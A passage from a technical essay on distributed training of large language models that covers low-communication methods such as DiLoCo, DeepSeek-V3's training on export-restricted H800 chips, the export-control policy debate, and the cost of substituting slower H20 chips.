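| Eight-way, width 8,192, no overlap | 21% | 47% | 22% |
| The same, width 16,384 | 10% | 23% | 12% |
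| Four-way, width 8,192 | 9% | 20% | 10% |
| Eight-way, width 8,192, half hidden | 10% | 23% | 12% |
| Eight-way, width 8,192, all hidden | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The four-way row is the most useful to a developer limited to H800s. Splitting each matrix across four chips instead of eight cuts the H800's communication share to what the H100 had with eight. The developer then needs another way to fit the model into memory, such as using 16 pipeline stages instead of eight. With 32 microbatches and a plain schedule, this raises the idle share from 18 to 32 per cent, which would cancel nearly all of the saving. With 16 stages, the schedule that fills the idle time needs 31 microbatches and can eliminate this loss.

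Changes to the model's design can also reduce tensor-parallel traffic. Some models compute attention and the feed-forward part side by side and add the results, which halves the traffic because each layer needs one all-reduce instead of the standard two. A developer can instead train without tensor parallelism, as DeepSeek did with V3.

None of this requires unusual hardware, but it takes engineering time, and people have underestimated what it can achieve. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining a mixture-of-experts model of about a trillion parameters on shared public machines in Europe. Such a job had previously seemed unfeasible, partly because of interconnect bottlenecks.

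### Synchronising every hundred steps

Data parallelism can get by with far less bandwidth than even the scale-out network provides, if the copies stop synchronising at every step. In local SGD, each group of chips trains its own copy for many steps and only then combines it with the others. (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting parameters a little at a time along the gradient.)

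He, Zhuang and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Scaling Laws for Local SGD in Large Language Model Training*, give a formula for the share of time such a system spends computing. For m clusters that each compute at a total speed F, with a batch of b tokens, s local steps between synchronisations and a link of speed W,

**efficiency = 1 / (1 + 2(m − 1)F / (3bsW))**

The fraction in the denominator is the earlier ratio for data parallelism divided by the number of local steps. For example, eight clusters might train with a batch of four million tokens, each cluster having 1,024 chips that run at 300 teraFLOP/s apiece and a link of 40 gigabits per second. They would spend about 1 per cent of their time computing if they synchronised at every step, and 64 per cent with 128 local steps between synchronisations. The formula assumes that the chips stop computing while they synchronise.

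The best-known version is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

1. Every group starts from the same parameters.
2. Each group trains on its own share of the data for H steps, using an ordinary optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the old shared ones. The chips average these differences over all groups.
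4. A second, "outer" optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared parameters. Every group then starts again from the result.

In symbols, with θ for the shared parameters and θₘ for those of group m after its H steps,

**Δ = average over groups of (θ − θₘ)**

**new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)**

If the outer optimiser only subtracted Δ, the result would be the average of all the copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports that this produces much better models than averaging does.

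Synchronising every H steps divides the total traffic by H but does not reduce the peak, because all the parameters still have to cross the link at once while the chips wait. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and synchronises them at different times. The groups also keep training while a fragment is being sent and apply the result a few steps late, which does little harm if the delay is short. This overlaps communication with computation, as chips inside a cluster do, but over several steps.

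Sending fewer bits per value reduces traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo uses four bits instead of the usual 16 or 32. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated the exchange over 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre and found that using five bits instead of 16 let the link carry three times as many updates. On a network of only 22,000 parameters, five bits raised the final loss by 0.4 per cent, four bits by 1.8 per cent and three bits by 5.2 per cent. In long runs, rounding errors accumulated and the four-bit penalty grew to 86 per cent, but it vanished when the central hub applied the same rounded update as the groups. A single bit was enough for a language model of 70 million parameters early in training, but the same encoding failed on the small network trained to completion. How much precision a large model needs late in training is still unknown.

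In simulations with eight data centres, the method in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. The same team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A single H100 in a normal cluster has a network card about a hundred times as fast as those links.

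### What the saved bandwidth costs in quality

Between synchronisations the copies of the model drift apart, so averaging them gives a slightly different model from the one continuous synchronisation would have produced. He et al. found that the loss, the model's average prediction error, rises roughly in proportion to the number of local steps (the training steps each copy takes between synchronisations), up to about a thousand. With 32 local steps, the increase was small enough that the relation between model size and loss was nearly the same as in ordinary training. They fitted this relation on models of up to 800 million parameters and checked it on a model with three billion.

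Small experiments with longer intervals show a clearer penalty. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measures perplexity, a loss-based score where lower is better. With two groups, perplexity rose from 34.1 under ordinary data parallelism to 35.4 at 128 local steps and 36.4 at 512. With four groups, however, 128 local steps gave 33.3, better than ordinary data parallelism, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise or tuning.

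Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from scaling experiments with DiLoCo that going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing training compute by 1.5. If that trend held up to 10,000 groups, which is far beyond the data, training would need six times as much computation for the same result.

Google's newer results look better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a five-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using eight groups that synchronised every 24 steps. The model averaged 69.8 per cent on text benchmarks and 58.8 per cent on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 per cent for ordinary data parallelism. They report similarly close results for models of two to nine billion parameters and for two mixture-of-experts models, and argue that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

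The two findings may be closer than they look. A factor of 1.5 in compute usually changes a model's benchmark scores only slightly, and three of the team's conventional runs, which differed only in the rate of simulated hardware failures, scored from 69.7 to 70.1. Noise of that size could easily hide such a small change. The Google runs also synchronised much more often than the 500-step runs for which DiLoCo became known. It seems safest to assume that training with eight groups takes between zero and 50% more computation. *OpenDiLoCo*, an independent replication, concluded that DiLoCo can be effective in specific scenarios but is not necessarily a replacement for conventional training.

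Decoupled DiLoCo, a variant relevant to buyers with a mixture of chips, lets groups of chips train without waiting for one another. A central synchroniser merges whatever updates have arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data. The paper tests this with a two-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's TPU accelerators. The slowest groups were 18 per cent behind the fastest before further variation in speed was added. When every group had to wait for the slowest, the system spent 84 per cent of its time on useful work. Without waiting, that share rose to 100 per cent, but the text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 and the image score from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for late updates brought the scores back up to 55.3 and 37.0 and kept the chips fully busy.

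### Memory, and the largest runs so far

DiLoCo reduces data-parallel traffic, which was already easier to hide and never depended on the scale-up links, so it does not address the H800's particular weakness. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, point out that methods of this type still train the entire model on every node. For a large model, each node must therefore be a cluster in its own right, with all the traffic that tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism creates. DiLoCo can join several such clusters when no single site has enough chips, power or network capacity.

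The memory requirement has shaped companies' training runs over the internet. Macrocosmos AI's *Orion-100B* notes that the smallest participant's memory limits the size of the model, and that each participant in the large Covenant-72B project had to supply eight Nvidia B200s at about $50 an hour. Macrocosmos instead split its own model of about 100 billion parameters between the participants, which meant sending activations over the internet. As inside a server, this is more practical for wide models, because traffic grows in proportion to the model's width while the amount of arithmetic grows with the square of the width.

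Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, is one of the largest publicly downloadable models produced by a DiLoCo-type run. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a framework for training models above 100 billion parameters. 0G, the company behind it, says it used the framework to train a 107-billion-parameter model with 357 times less communication than ordinary all-reduce. That run was a demonstration of the framework, so it is weaker evidence about the quality of the finished model.

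Parameter counts also overstate the scale of these projects, because many of them trained on modest amounts of data. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional runs. The Llama-sized run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would use 40 to 400 times as much compute as those internet runs. Google's five-billion-parameter comparison, which is much better controlled, used only about 3 × 10²² FLOP.

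Synchronisation time has not been the main obstacle. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models this way, reported keeping its chips computing for 90 to 95 per cent of the time in an early run across two continents. Its larger run, which trained the ten-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1, alternated 38 minutes of training with seven of synchronisation, so the chips were training for about 84 per cent of the time, without streaming or four-bit values. Epoch AI expects the difficulty of assembling enough chips to limit such runs, and does not expect bandwidth to do so any time soon. The largest active network it found in December 2025 delivered 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about as much as 2,300 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

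## How DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips

DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024 on a single cluster of 2,048 H800s. The chips had to exchange data throughout every training step, over links that Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 export rules. Two papers by the company's engineers explain how they trained the model despite the slower links. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) mainly covers the model and its software, and a paper by Zhao and colleagues covers the hardware.

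### A network with room for 16,384 chips

The cluster has 256 servers with eight H800s each. Nvidia had cut the chips' NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, or 200 in each direction, and DeepSeek could use about 160 of that 200. Each server also has eight network cards, one per chip, that run at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. DeepSeek's engineers count on about 40 gigabytes per second from each card, after allowing for delays and small messages.

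Servers built around the H100 usually have eight network cards too, so the eight here are hardly an extra, although Zhao and colleagues present them as compensation for the slower NVLink. In an earlier paper, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek had already planned one card per chip for its next cluster, because mixture-of-experts models need fast exchange among all the chips.

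DeepSeek connected its servers through eight separate networks, called planes. The first chip in every server connects to the first plane, the second chip to the second plane, and so on. Each plane has two layers of 64-port switches, which can connect at most 2,048 chips, so the eight planes together have room for 16,384. Connecting more than 2,048 chips would normally require a third layer. Zhao and colleagues estimate the network's cost at about $4,400 per chip, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer network.

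The drawback is that a chip cannot send data directly to a chip on another plane, but must first pass it to a neighbour in its own server. To see whether this slowed training, the engineers rewired the cluster and also ran V3 on a conventional network. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day with eight planes and 272.5 billion with the conventional network, a difference well within normal variation.

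DeepSeek's engineers designed the network for a cluster eight times as large as the one they built. They could install only just over 2,000 chips, "due to policy and regulatory constraints", according to Zhao and colleagues.

### Expert parallelism instead of tensor parallelism

Slow NVLink hampers tensor parallelism most, because that method splits each weight matrix across chips. V3 has a width of 7,168 and uses about as many weights per token in each layer as a standard layer of that width, so the earlier formula gives a fair estimate of the communication time that eight-way tensor parallelism would have needed. With chips computing at half their peak speed, communication would have taken 54 per cent as long as computing on the H800 and 24 per cent as long on the H100. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided tensor parallelism in training because of the limited NVLink bandwidth.

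DeepSeek then needed another way to fit 671 billion parameters into memory. A mixture-of-experts model makes this easier because most of its weights are in the experts, which developers can place on different chips without splitting any matrix. All but the first three of V3's 61 layers have 256 experts for the router to choose from, plus one shared expert that processes every token. DeepSeek divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages of about four layers each and spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so each chip holds four whole experts from each such layer in its stage. A full set of experts occupies 1,024 chips, so the cluster trained two sets in parallel.

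Several smaller measures saved memory. The chips recalculated some intermediate results that took little compute during the backward pass instead of storing them, and kept others in 8-bit form. The engineers kept a running average of the parameters, which they used to check progress, in the servers' ordinary memory.

Without tensor parallelism, the heaviest traffic moved from NVLink to the scale-out network, which Nvidia had left at full speed. But V3 has many narrow experts, each with an inner width of only 2,048. By the earlier estimate, network communication for experts of that size takes more than three times as long as their arithmetic. DeepSeek had to reduce this traffic and then overlap the rest with computation.

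### Sending each token to at most four servers

In every expert layer, V3's router picks eight of the 256 experts for each token. If sending the token's vector over the network once takes time t, sending it separately to eight experts in other servers would take 8t.

DeepSeek avoided some of these transfers by sending only one copy of a token to each server that held any of its chosen experts. The copy went to the chip in the same position as the sender, which kept it on one plane of the network, and that chip forwarded it over NVLink to the neighbours that held the chosen experts. If the router picked experts at random, a token's eight experts would be spread over 5.3 of the eight servers on average, so forwarding alone would save about a third of the network traffic.

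The rest of the saving comes from restricting the router's choice, which DeepSeek calls node-limited routing.

1. The router scores all 256 experts for the token.
2. For each of the eight servers, which hold 32 experts apiece, it adds up the two highest scores.
3. It keeps the four servers with the highest totals.
4. It picks the eight highest-scoring experts on those four servers.

No token goes to more than four servers, so the network time is at most 4t.

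This design also suits the H800's link speeds. NVLink's usable bandwidth is 160 gigabytes per second, 3.2 times the network card's 50, so NVLink can forward a vector to an average of 3.2 experts in the time the card takes to receive it. A token could therefore use about 13 experts on four servers before NVLink became the slower link, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. V3 uses eight, an average of two per server when the token goes to four. NVLink therefore has spare capacity even on the H800, and the H100's faster NVLink would have done little to speed up this exchange.

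DeepSeek also sent vectors to the experts with 8 bits per value (a format called FP8) instead of 16, which halves the traffic in that direction. The results return at 16 bits because training is more sensitive to errors there, so round-trip traffic falls by a quarter. The four-server limit and the 8-bit format together lower the earlier estimate from about 3.2 times the experts' arithmetic to about 1.2 times. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gives a computation-to-communication ratio of roughly one to one.

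The engineers also tried to compress the data on the return trip, using a logarithmic number format they designed. On models of about seven billion parameters, a 10-bit version did about as well as an ordinary 16-bit format. But the H800 calculates logarithms slowly, and the conversion could have added 50 to 100 per cent overhead to the exchange, so they left it out.

All of this assumes that tokens spread evenly over the experts. Developers usually encourage this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score when the router chose between experts. After each training step, the software lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The bonus did not affect how much weight the model gave to an expert's output. DeepSeek kept only a very small penalty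 to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

### Hiding the remaining traffic

Communication took as long as computation, so a chip that did one and then the other would do arithmetic only half the time. DeepSeek overlapped the two with a pipeline schedule called DualPipe.

DualPipe has each chip work on two microbatches at once, one in its forward pass and one in its backward pass. It splits the work on each into attention, sending tokens to the experts, the experts' arithmetic, and collecting the results. While either microbatch's tokens are travelling, the chip computes attention or expert outputs for the other. This works because neither microbatch needs the other's results. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that the overlap can completely hide both the expert traffic and the traffic between pipeline stages.

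To have a forward and a backward pass available at the same time, DualPipe feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends. This also reduces the time when chips wait for work at the start and end of a step. With S stages, the idle time per step is

**plain schedule: (S − 1)(F + B)**

**DualPipe: (S/2 − 1)(P + B − 3W)**

where F is the time for a forward pass through one stage, B the time for a backward pass, W the part of B spent on the gradients of the weights, and P the time for an overlapped forward and backward pair. Suppose that B is twice F, that W is half of B and that P is simply F plus B. With V3's 16 stages, the idle time then falls from 45 forward passes to 14.

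Zhao and colleagues report that one training step on about 63 million tokens took 19.9 seconds. The overlapped passes took 14.0 seconds, and the chips were idle in the pipeline for 2.1 seconds, or about 10 per cent of the step.

### What the workarounds cost

Moving data this way occupies part of the chip. The H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the circuits that do its arithmetic, and V3's training software set aside up to 20 of them, or 15 per cent, for communication. The reserved ones passed data between the network and NVLink, added up results from different experts and converted number formats. If every multiprocessor doing arithmetic were always busy, the same calculations would take 18 per cent longer on 112 than on all 132.

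The export rules are only part of the reason, perhaps a small part, that DeepSeek used some of each chip's multiprocessors for communication. The H100 has the same architecture and would also need multiprocessors to forward tokens between the network and NVLink. Zhao and colleagues ask chip makers in general to build separate hardware for these tasks.

DualPipe also has to keep two copies of the parameters, and DeepSeek had enough memory for them because it had spread the experts across many chips. The four-server limit narrows the router's choice of experts, so the network partly determined the model's design. The scheme also took skilled programmers, who wrote their own communication routines, partly in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, to reduce interference with simultaneous arithmetic. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* lists this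 custom communication software among the main advances in V3. A company with less able programmers would have lost more time to the slow links. DeepSeek's papers don't give the cost of this labour.

### Tokens, GPU-hours and dollars

In pre-training, the main stage, DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. This took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and the final training to follow instructions took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost $5.576 million.

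This figure became famous as the cost of V3, but it covers only the final run. The technical report says the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. It also assumes the chips were rented, whereas a company that owns its chips has to buy them first. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, put the price of 50,000 chips of this generation at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, V3's 2,048 chips would have cost about $41 million. Amodei was discussing reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned 50,000 such chips. If it did, he argued, its total spending was not vastly different from that of American AI companies. By his account, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost Anthropic a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so people who compared DeepSeek's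 $6 million with American billions were comparing the cost of one run with the spending of whole companies.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* notes that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 used about twice as much compute as V3 and did much worse on benchmarks, and attributes the gap to improvements in V3's design. Some readers doubted that so little compute could produce so good a model, but DeepSeek's figures are at least consistent with one another. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens at 272.8 billion a day would take 54 days, which matches the reported GPU-hours. Both numbers come from DeepSeek, so this only checks consistency, but understated GPU-hours would tend to imply an implausibly high utilisation, and V3's is ordinary.

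### Utilisation compared with Llama 3 on H100s

Pre-training V3 took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming six FLOP per token for each of the 37 billion parameters that the model uses per token. The H800s could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same 2.664 million GPU-hours if they had run at their 16-bit peak.

**utilisation = (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion) / (2.664 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion) ≈ 35%**

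Zhao and colleagues report higher utilisation, 39 and 44 per cent, because they count more computation per token. The rule of six covers multiplication by the model's weights but omits the part of attention that compares tokens with one another. Including that part raises the computation from 222 to 250 billion FLOP per token and utilisation to 39 per cent. The 44 per cent figure also counts comparisons of each token with later ones, which the model is not allowed to use and efficient software skips.

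| What counts as useful work | Billion FLOP per token | Peak used | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 222 | 16-bit | 35% |
| Weights and necessary attention | 250 | 16-bit | 39% |
| Weights and all attention | 280 | 16-bit | 44% |
| Weights only | 222 | 8-bit | 17% |

The last row matters because V3 did most of its matrix multiplication in 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak is twice as high. Epoch AI used an 8-bit peak and got about 23 per cent, but it assumed a slower version of the H800 than the one Zhao and colleagues describe. Using the correct version gives 17 per cent. V3 could not have reached the full 8-bit rate, because DeepSeek kept attention and other sensitive steps at higher precision and had to correct for the H800's imprecise 8-bit addition.

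For comparison, Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on H100s, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. The training took 30.84 million GPU-hours, according to Willison's *DeepSeek v3*.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | Up to 16,384 H100s |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
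| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GPU-hours | 2.66 million | 30.84 million |
| Utilisation, weights only | 35% | 35% |
| Utilisation, developer's figure | 39–44% | 38–43% |
| Tensor parallelism | None | Eight-way |
| Main number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |

By the same formula, the two runs come out equal. This shows that an H800 cluster can do about as much useful work per chip as a well-run H100 cluster. It doesn't show whether slower links reduced DeepSeek's efficiency, because the runs differ in too many other ways. DeepSeek used faster 8-bit arithmetic. It also had far fewer chips, which helps, as Meta's utilisation fell from 43 to 41 per cent when it went from 8,192 chips to 16,384. But Meta's model was easier to run, since a dense model has large matrices and no expert traffic.

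### How far the result carries

Nobody has published a training run of V3 on H100s, so the exact effect of the H800's slower links on training speed is unknown. The evidence suggests that the same software would have run only slightly faster on H100s, because the network cards would have been the same, the expert traffic does not fill even the H800's NVLink, and DualPipe overlaps most of the remaining communication with computation. But a developer with H100s could have made different design choices, such as using tensor parallelism with fewer pipeline stages or sending each token to more servers. Nobody knows whether that would have produced a better model for the same money.

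The result provides no evidence about training on chips with slower arithmetic. Every remedy DeepSeek used reduces, moves or hides communication, and relies on the H800 having the H100's full arithmetic speed. Training in 8-bit numbers speeds up arithmetic on both chips, so it does not close any gap between them.

V3's training run was also small for its time. Llama 3 405B, released five months earlier, used nearly 12 times as much compute. At V3's pace, DeepSeek's cluster would have needed about 630 days for a run of that size. A full network of 16,384 H800s, which DeepSeek never had, could have done it in just under 80 days at the same utilisation.

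There is no obvious reason why NVLink speed would make a cluster of that size fail, since each token's expert traffic stays within a group of eight servers, however many groups there are. The scaling problems Meta describes would affect either chip. Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 2,048 would have about one a day.

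Other companies have also trained models on H800s. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that it had used them to train Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are used per token. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is slightly less than V3 used, so K2 supports the method only at about V3's scale. An and colleagues mention that Alibaba built its own network for training language models on H800s. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* uses the H800's peak speed as the default in its cost estimates for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and assumes 15 to 35 per cent utilisation in pre-training. V3 would be at the top of that range, and a typical Chinese run would get less computation from each chip.

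### The dispute over export controls

V3 attracted little attention outside the field until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent. Many commentators then judged American chip controls by DeepSeek's success.

In *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 2025), John Villasenor argued that the controls may be speeding up China's progress because Chinese engineers are finding ways to use limited computing resources more efficiently. He added that overly broad controls reduce American companies' sales and do little for American leadership in AI. In *AI's Emerging Paradox* (2025), Rinehart argued that DeepSeek challenges the assumption that leading models need massive computing resources that only better-funded Western companies have.

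In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argued that V3 had exposed a flaw in the 2022 rules, which the government had since corrected. By their account, the Commerce Department recognised the mistake within a month but didn't fix it until October 2023. They argued that if it had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing performance than the H800. V3's engineering supports their point that limiting link speed did little to stop a capable developer.

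Lin and Heim also rejected the idea that scarcity had made DeepSeek inventive. Over 12 years, they wrote, better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, and companies with plenty of chips had contributed to this too. If scarcity led to better ideas, start-ups with little compute would be ahead of the large companies. Any new method that makes training cheaper is also worth more to a company with more chips to use it on.

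Amodei made a similar argument based on costs. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3, in his view, was about a factor of two behind the best American models of a year earlier, so a cost eight times lower than theirs would have been normal progress. He also argued that the controls were meant to keep China from getting the millions of chips that he expected the most advanced systems to need in 2026 or 2027, not a few tens of thousands. On this view, a run on 2,048 chips cannot show whether the controls work.

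DeepSeek's history counts against the claim that export controls made it efficient. In 2021, a year before the first controls, its engineers built Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of 10,000 A100s. To save money, they used the PCIe version of the chip, which plugs into a standard expansion slot, and at first did without NVLink. They also had eight chips share a single 200-gigabit network card, so each had a sixteenth of the network bandwidth of an H800 in the V3 cluster. An and colleagues report that Fire-Flyer 2 achieved about 80 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's own A100 systems for half the price and with 40 per cent less energy.

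Fire-Flyer 2 also needed software to make up for slow links. The engineers had the servers' main processors add up the gradients, which let each server exchange them at 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's standard library. Training a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 320 chips instead of 40 achieved 93 per cent of the ideal speed-up, but this fell to 76 per cent at 640 chips. The engineers later added NVLink between pairs of chips because large language models needed it. By the time Nvidia slowed the H800, DeepSeek's engineers had been working around slow links for years. The controls did influence particular choices in V3, such as dropping tensor parallelism.

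The defenders' case also has weak points. DeepSeek trained V3 about a year after the ban on the H800, with chips that Amodei thought had probably arrived before it, so a mistake in the rules can still matter long after officials correct it. The cost trends that make V3 look ordinary also limit what any control can achieve. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a training run every eight months, a developer with 6.7 times less compute can do the same run about 22 months later. Lin and Heim accept that controls are a cumulative constraint rather than an absolute barrier, so the disagreement is partly over how much such a delay is worth. V3 has no bearing on Villasenor's point about lost American sales.

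Evidence from DeepSeek suggests that the export controls held it back. The company used an eighth of its network's capacity, and RAND quotes its founder, Liang Wenfeng, as calling "the embargo on high-end chips" its main constraint. *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (Ball, 2025) likewise concludes that the company's success did not invalidate the controls, though it exposed weaknesses in American AI policy.

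Heim and Huang argued in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that real restrictions had begun only in October 2023, so it was premature to call them ineffective. The US government has since approved large numbers of H200s for China, which makes the restrictions' effect harder to judge. Chinese developers have therefore spent little time under the strict limits on chips' arithmetic performance that Lin and Heim had in mind.

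## What is lost when slower chips are used in larger numbers

DeepSeek had to work around slow links between fast chips, whereas a developer with H20s has to work around the slowness of the chips themselves. The H20's scale-up links match the H100's, but it takes 6.7 H20s to equal the peak arithmetic speed of one H100. The ratio in practice could be higher or lower, depending on how well a much larger cluster of slower chips maintains its utilisation.

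### Why the H20's links are seldom the bottleneck

A chip that computes slowly also produces data for other chips slowly, so a link of a given speed keeps up with it more easily. In the earlier examples, tensor-parallel traffic drops from 21 per cent of compute time on the H100 to about 3 per cent on the H20. Expert traffic over the scale-out network drops from 80 to 12 per cent if each H20 has its own 400-gigabit network card. Even for experts as narrow as DeepSeek-V3's, the exchange would take about half as long as the arithmetic on the H20, compared with more than three times as long on the H800. A developer with H20s could leave out much of DeepSeek's engineering.

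*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) provides some experimental support for this. It compares the same training job on A100s and H100s, using the best way of dividing the work on each. Utilisation was 59.7 per cent on the A100s and 40.8 per cent on the H100s. The H100's peak arithmetic speed is 3.2 times the A100's, but its NVLink is only 1.5 times as fast, so it spent more of its time waiting for data and did only 2.2 times as much work as an A100 in the same period.

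If H20s reached the A100's utilisation, 4.6 of them would replace one H100. This estimate is optimistic because the experiment used equal numbers of the two types of chip, while the H20 cluster would have to be several times larger.

Utilisation can be lower still on newer chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for pre-training on Nvidia B300s, which have a 16-bit peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s. At that rate, a B300 does only about 1.2 times the work of an H100 at 40 per cent. The B200 has the same 16-bit peak, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists it with 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth. Its NVLink is also twice as fast. Its bandwidth has therefore roughly kept pace with its arithmetic speed, so faster arithmetic probably isn't the main reason for the lower utilisation. The model and software also differ from those in the H100 runs.

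### Critical batch size

Using more chips causes losses of its own, because a training step contains a limited amount of work to share out. Enlarging the batch helps little beyond the critical batch size, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph define with a formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

**progress per step = greatest possible progress / (1 + c / b)**

Progress is the reduction in the model's loss, b is the batch size in tokens, and c is the critical batch size. When b is far below c, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress. When b equals c, a step makes half the progress it would with an infinitely large batch, and further increases bring rapidly diminishing returns.

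Suppose a developer training at the critical batch size replaces each H100 with 6.7 H20s and makes the batch 6.7 times larger, so that each H20 processes as many tokens per step as an H100 did. By the formula, the number of steps would fall only by a factor of 1.7, while each step would take 6.7 times as long. To reach the same result, the run would process 3.8 times as many tokens and take 3.8 times as long. The developer would do better to keep the original batch size and give each chip less work.

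The critical batch size grows as the model improves, because a good model's remaining errors are harder to detect in a small sample. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it grows with the sixth root of training compute, although DeepSeek's researchers have reported growth closer to the cube root. With sixth-root growth, a run with ten times the compute uses a batch 1.5 times as large and 3.2 times as many tokens, so it has 2.2 times as many steps. To finish in the same three months, each step must take less than half as long, whatever chips the developer uses.

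### Dividing a fixed batch among more chips

Matching the arithmetic throughput of the 4,096 H100s in the earlier 64-billion-parameter example takes about 27,400 H20s. With the batch fixed at 4.2 million tokens, each chip's average share falls from 1,024 tokens to 153. But an H20 takes 6.7 times as long to process each token, so a step's arithmetic takes the same time on both clusters. This makes replacing fast chips with slow ones much easier than adding more fast chips, which would have to finish each step sooner.

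The developer can use the additional chips to hold more copies of the model, 428 instead of 64. Each chip then exchanges as many gradients as before, over an equally fast network and in the same time, so gradient traffic stays at 10 per cent of compute time. The H20's high bandwidth relative to its arithmetic gives no advantage for this traffic. A buyer who saved money by having four H20s share one network card would raise the figure to 40 per cent, before any overlap with computation.

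With more copies of the model, each copy has fewer tokens to divide, so it needs smaller microbatches to keep its pipeline full. Memory bandwidth limits how small they can be. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the smallest microbatch that memory can keep up with is 591 tokens on the H100 but 74 on the H20, because the H20 has slower arithmetic and more memory bandwidth. The table uses these minimum sizes for the example's eight-stage pipeline with the plain schedule. It also includes an imaginary chip with the H100's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth both divided by 6.7.

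| Chip | Tokens per copy | Smallest microbatch | Microbatches | Idle share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 65,500 | 591 | 111 | 6% |
| H20 | 9,800 | 74 | 132 | 5% |
| H100 with everything 6.7 times slower | 9,800 | 591 | 17 | 30% |

The H20's high memory bandwidth therefore matters in training as well as in serving users. Developers lose much more when they use large numbers of chips that are slower in every respect.

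The developer could instead use a deeper pipeline to spread each copy of the model over more chips, for example with 86 copies, each split into 40 stages of two layers. This reduces gradient traffic, but with the example's original 32 microbatches the chips would be idle 55 per cent of the time. Very small microbatches bring idle time back down to about 6 per cent, and the schedule that fills it with weight-gradient calculations could in principle remove it.

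### Latency and additional network layers

Latency is the fixed delay before an operation or a message completes, however little data it involves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100. They give figures of about 10 microseconds for an all-reduce among the eight GPUs of a server and about 1 microsecond for a single InfiniBand message.

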